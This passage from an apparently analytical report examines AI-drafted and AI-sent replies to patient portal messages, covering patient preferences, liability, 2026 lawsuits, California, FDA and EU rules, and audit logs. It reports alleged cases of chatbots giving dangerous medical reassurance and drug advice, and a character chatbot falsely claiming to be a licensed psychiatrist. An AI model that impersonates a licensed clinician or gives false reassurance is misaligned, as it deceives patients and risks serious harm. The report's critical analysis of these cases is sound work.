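Patients distinguish between kinds of request too. In a survey of 1,185 patients, 57.4% preferred a faster AI answer for logistical questions, while 63.1% would wait for a clinician when the question was medical. This broadly supports sorting messages by risk, but both majorities are modest. If a health system followed the majority preference for everyone, more than four in ten patients would get AI answers to logistical questions without having preferred them, and over a third would wait for a clinician on medical questions without having chosen to.

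A health system could let patients choose, for instance with one button for an immediate AI answer and another for the care team. That respects their preferences but makes them responsible for deciding which messages need a clinician. The woman with the puffy lips thinks she is asking for a refill, so she might well press the button for the faster answer. Her willingness to use the software wouldn't mean her message is safe for it to answer, so the system would still have to check for symptoms and override her choice if it found one.

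Preferences may also depend on the length of the wait. A patient who would gladly wait two hours for her doctor's reply might prefer one from the software on a Friday evening if her doctor wouldn't answer until Monday. A health system that surveys its patients about their preferences should therefore give them realistic waiting times and explain what the software can do if it detects an emergency.

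Telling patients that AI wrote a reply can change how they judge it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports an online experiment in which people found more empathy in an answer when they believed a physician had written it. Those participants were judging answers to strangers' questions on a forum. Patients might react more strongly if they had written to a doctor they had known for years, or hardly at all if they had only asked about the clinic's opening hours.

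This gives a health system that watches its satisfaction scores a reason to play down the AI or not mention it, which is one argument for disclosure laws. But a slightly lower score isn't necessarily a bad result. A patient who knows that no clinician has read her message may be more likely to check the advice carefully, or to call the clinic about her lips, than one who assumes her doctor wrote the reply.

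Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with AI before the renewal questions begin, and to offer a human physician throughout. From the second phase, the company must also report how often patients ask for a physician. Unlike a survey, these reports will show what patients do when they have a real choice. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is already "off the charts," with many people returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

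However, these patients chose an AI service and liked it enough to come back. The state acknowledges that it doesn't know how they differ from other patients. Most portal users signed up to reach their own clinic, not to use an AI service, so a rule that suits Doctronic's customers may not suit them.

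## Who is responsible when a reply harms a patient?

A patient who accepts an AI reply has not agreed to bear the consequences if it is wrong. Suppose the woman taking lisinopril reads at noon that her refill is on its way, that her blood test was normal, and that slight puffiness is usually harmless. She takes her next tablet that evening. During the night her tongue swells, and she spends four days in intensive care.

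A patient harmed by a reply could seek compensation from the clinician, the health system, the maker of the portal software or the maker of the language model. In the United States, her chances against each depend heavily on whether a clinician approved the reply.

### When a clinician approved the draft

Most American claims for medical harm rest on negligence. The woman would have to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional, and injured her as a result. The duty is clear, because the clinician was answering a patient of the practice. The case that the clinician fell below the standard also looks strong, because lip swelling is a known danger of lisinopril and a careful doctor would have asked about it. The clinician is still to blame even though software wrote the sentence, because she chose to send it.

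Causation is harder to prove, because the swelling can return even after a patient stops the drug. The clinician's lawyer could also argue that without AI the reply would not have arrived until the next morning, so the woman would have taken the evening tablet anyway.

The health system would usually be a defendant too. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The health system may also have been negligent itself, for instance if it gave clinicians 30 seconds per message or knew that they missed most errors and did nothing. Its insurer often pays, but the clinician still suffers consequences, because an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named practitioner must report it to a federal database that hospitals check before hiring.

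The woman could try a product liability claim against the software maker. Product liability makes a company answer for injuries from a defective product, in some cases even if the company was careful. She might argue that the tool's design is defective because it drafts reassurance about a new symptom without asking a question. But American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The company would also blame the clinician, whose job was to catch the error. Microsoft laid the basis for that argument in its 2023 footnote about clinical judgment.

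The model maker is the hardest party to hold liable. It sold a general-purpose component and did not choose the instructions or the chart extracts. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier substantially helped design the finished product. If the software never gave the model the date when the woman started lisinopril, the fault lies outside the model.

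### When the AI replied directly

If no clinician read the reply, the woman has no careless reviewer to sue. The health system's vicarious liability also becomes uncertain, because it normally requires a negligent employee, and software isn't an employee. A court could instead treat the chatbot's reply as the health system's own statement. A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information from its website's chatbot.

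Otherwise the woman would have to show that the health system was careless in how it chose, tested or monitored the chatbot. The health system's safety records could help either side. If red-teaming found under-triage, the report is evidence that the health system looked for dangers, but also that it knew of one when it launched the chatbot. A health system that never tested would be even harder to defend, though managers worried about such reports might conclude that it is safer not to test.

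Her claim against the software maker is stronger than before, since no clinician reviewed the reply before she received it. A court would probably ask whether a safer design was practical. It was, because the software could have referred patients to a nurse whenever they reported a new symptom within a month of starting a drug. The company might answer that it had told her the chatbot was not a doctor.

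### The lawsuits of 2026

Plaintiffs have begun to test these arguments against consumer chatbots. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), he claims that when he had repeated dizzy spells, GPT-4o advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in the hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had likely caused it.

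Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective product design and practicing medicine without a license, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health*. He also wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. PatientGPT already does something similar when it recommends urgent care, which could show a court that such a design is feasible.

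OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. The second point is about causation and may be a strong argument, because Winters made many decisions over several months. A portal patient who got one wrong answer and followed it the same day would have a simpler case on causation.

Two other suits concern drugs. A Texas couple claims that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son it was safe to combine Xanax with kratom, a supplement, before he died of an overdose. David Rosenthal says the chatbot helped him choose medications and gave him dosage instructions before he was hospitalized, according to CBS News' October report *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. These are all allegations, and none involves a hospital's portal. OpenAI made both the model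 and the product in each case, so the suits won't show how a court would divide blame between a company such as K Health and the company whose model it uses.

State officials, by contrast, can act before anyone is hurt. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose website lets users talk to invented characters. The board alleges that a character named "Emilie" claimed to be a psychiatrist with a Pennsylvania license, gave an investigator an invalid license number and said it could assess him for depression. The law cited in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. The board relied on ordinary licensing law and did not need a statute about AI, as Mondaq's *Character Flaw* points out.

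A hospital's chatbot that identifies itself as software carries much less legal risk than "Emilie". But if it tells a patient whether to take her next tablet, a medical board could still ask who is practicing medicine. Utah removed some of this uncertainty for Doctronic by granting it a regulatory waiver, which most health systems don't have.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over how it promoted ChatGPT, alleging in part that people came to think the chatbot could diagnose illness. New York's attorney general then led a group of states in demanding company records, including those on how OpenAI handles health data.

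### Should the clinician who signs answer for the draft?

If clinicians must approve drafts quickly, they may get the blame for errors they can't reliably catch. Suppose a clinician uses four drafts a day for 220 days a year. If 2% are seriously wrong and she misses 70% of those, as in the earlier example, she sends about 12 seriously wrong replies a year under her own name. She did not choose the tool, set the number of messages or write the mistakes.

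Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a human supervisor can similarly absorb the blame for a system she has little control over.

Many doctors nevertheless think that whoever signs the reply should answer for it. Several of the physicians whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said the user is ethically responsible. One said that if a physician doesn't vet a message properly, "the ethics is on the part of the physician, not the AI." Another pointed out that a doctor can send a thoughtless reply without AI. In its 2024 guidance on AI, the Federation of State Medical Boards similarly expects a physician who follows an AI recommendation to be able to give a reason for doing so.

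There is also a practical argument for this view. Only the clinician sees the message, the draft and the chart before the reply can harm the patient, and she would have less reason to read the draft if she were not responsible for it.

But negligence law may not work well when most reviewers miss errors. Courts compare a clinician with reasonably careful colleagues, and in Biro's experiment 19 of 20 physicians sent at least one faulty reply. A defense expert could cite such results to argue that missing the error was normal. That argument gets stronger as more reviewers miss errors, and the woman could lose her case because of it. Courts don't have to accept it, since they can find a common practice careless.

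It is probably fairest for the health system to bear most of the financial cost, because it decides how many messages each clinician handles, can measure errors across thousands of replies, and can change the tool or stop using it. A clinician who sends replies without opening the patient's message should still answer for that personally. Vicarious liability already divides the money roughly this way, but licensing boards judge the individual clinician. Hu and colleagues also conclude that accountability extends beyond physicians to the people who develop and govern the software.

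### California: a notice, unless someone has read the reply

California law distinguishes between reviewed and direct replies. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when a message about clinical matters was written with generative AI. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout a chat. The message must also explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters need no notice.

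The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed." The woman would therefore see a warning and instructions for contacting the clinic if the AI replied to her directly, but not if a clinician had approved the same sentences.

The exemption covers replies that a clinician has "read and reviewed," but the law doesn't define that phrase, set a minimum time or require anyone to keep a record. Still, the phrase must require some actual reading. The drafts in the Mass General Brigham study averaged 169 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a clinician who sent a draft of that length after six seconds can't have read it all. But nobody is likely to find out unless a patient complains or a regulator asks for the logs, so in practice a clinician who only glances at a draft will often be able to rely on the exemption.

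AB 3030's exemption for reviewed replies gives clinics a reason to have a clinician quickly approve a reply instead of adding a disclaimer, especially if patients think less of answers they know came from AI. But the exemption does have a purpose. One physician interviewed by Hu and colleagues worried that a disclaimer would make patients doubt a message she had checked. A psychiatrist had removed disclaimers for patients who were paranoid about technology. Other physicians thought patients should consent before anyone used AI to answer them, which AB 3030 doesn't require, whether or not a clinician reviews the reply.

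The exemption also depends on who reads the draft. California doesn't license medical assistants, so a draft checked only by a medical assistant apparently still needs the notice. Medical assistants often send the replies, so a clinic that assumes any human check is enough could routinely break the law.

The Medical Board of California, which disciplines physicians who break this law, supported the bill (*Legislative Analysis*, 2024). But a commentary on LexBlog notes that the law does not regulate what the messages say. A clinic could include the required notice and still give the woman advice that puts her in intensive care.

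A second law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It bars AI products from using words that imply a licensed person is giving the advice, and counts each use as a separate violation. AB 3030 applies to care providers, but AB 489 also covers companies that develop or deploy the technology. A direct reply signed "Your nurse, Anna" would clearly violate it. A reply that a doctor sent unread under her own name is a harder case, because she is real and licensed but the AI wrote the advice.

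AB 489 encourages companies to label their products honestly, but it doesn't make the advice safer, because a chatbot labeled as software can still miss a symptom such as swelling.

A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients they use it, so review doesn't remove the need for disclosure. Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy with patients the same year.

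### When does the FDA regulate the software?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exclusion. Software escapes device regulation under it only if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
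2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for them independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition. The FDA states that functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device." In one of the agency's examples, software that warns a doctor not to prescribe certain beta-blockers to a patient with asthma can fall outside device regulation. The exclusion would not apply if a portal chatbot gave the same warning to the patient, as GPT-5.5 did in Amazon's benchmark.

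However, a company doesn't always need the FDA's permission to launch a product that meets the definition. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some types of software, and says it will apply its existing policies to tools for patients. In a pilot called TEMPO, companies can collect real-world data without first getting authorization, according to MedTech Dive. So a hospital can't tell from the guidance whether it can start using a chatbot right away.

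#### AI drafts under the FDA's conditions

A clinician sees an AI draft before the patient does, so the maker can argue that the software meets the third condition. But the software must offer support without giving a specific directive, and a draft often tells the patient to do one particular thing. In 2022 the FDA treated a single recommendation as a reason to regulate software. It now says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), which discussed an earlier January version of the guidance, called the change significant but "a bit confusing."

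The fourth condition may be harder to meet. The FDA recommends that software show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and point out any that are missing. A polished paragraph that calls puffiness harmless but cites no source and doesn't mention the new drug gives the clinician little to review. The agency also excludes software intended for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

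The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, so a maker can meet it even if busy clinicians skim every draft. The rule gives companies a good reason to show their sources, but none to check whether anyone looks at them. The FDA acknowledges the problem in its guidance, which describes automation bias, including the failure to act because the software gave no prompt.

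#### The discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A system that renews lisinopril prescriptions by itself would therefore rank as riskier than one that lists options for a doctor. The document is not guidance and changes no policy.

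According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper leaves open which functions count as devices. It is clearer that the device maker must evaluate the finished product and can't simply rely on the reputation of the model inside it. Model makers could voluntarily give the FDA information about their models for device makers to refer to, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorize the models for any medical use.

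This approach would suit portals, where many failures come from missing chart data or poor escalation. But it could cause problems when a model maker updates its model and the device maker doesn't notice. The FDA asked whether contracts or technical controls could prevent this. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

### The European rules

In the European Union, review by a clinician doesn't exempt software from the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale, even if only doctors read the output. The requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases. Because of these rules, the Groningen hospital instructed GPT-4 to give no medical advice.

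The EU's AI Act also requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers replies sent without clinician review, but it seems not to cover a draft that a doctor reads and sends, since the patient is then dealing with the doctor.

The Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" systems would matter more. Makers must help human supervisors remain aware of automation bias. They must also build in automatic logs, which the organizations using the systems must keep for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

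American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one. The directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It allows a court to presume that a product was defective if the product's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove.

### What records would show whether anyone reviewed the reply?

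If the woman sued, her lawyer would want to know what the clinician saw and did before sending the reply. The final message alone can't show that. The health system would need to keep several other records:

| Record | What it could show in her case |
|---|---|
| Her original message | The words about her lips were there to read |
| The draft, the instructions, the chart extracts and the model version | Whether the model knew about the new drug, and whether it invented the potassium result |
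| The reviewer's name and license, and the times of opening and sending | Whether a qualified person had time to read the draft |
| The parts of the chart that the reviewer opened | Whether anyone checked the blood test |
| The changes between the draft and the reply | What the reviewer corrected or added |
| For a direct reply, the whole conversation and any alarms | Whether the software detected the danger, and when a person learned of it |

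Much of this information probably exists already, since Epic's software logs every click. In the woman's case, the log might show that the clinician opened the draft at 8:02:10, opened no test results and sent the reply at 8:02:16. That would be strong evidence that the clinician did not review the draft. If the clinician had opened the potassium result and spent two minutes on the message, her defense would be much stronger, even though she missed the swelling.

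A log can't show what a clinician was thinking. She may have the draft open for five minutes while she talks to a colleague, or send it quickly because she has just phoned the patient. If managers judge reviewers by minutes on the screen, some will leave drafts open to improve their figures. A short note explaining why the reviewer accepted advice about a symptom would be better evidence, though it takes time to write.

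Health systems also have to save the draft when the software generates it, because they may not be able to recreate it later. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, before Winters sued over its advice. If a clinic had kept only the final reply to the woman, nobody could tell whether the clinician had missed the false reassurance in the draft or written it herself.
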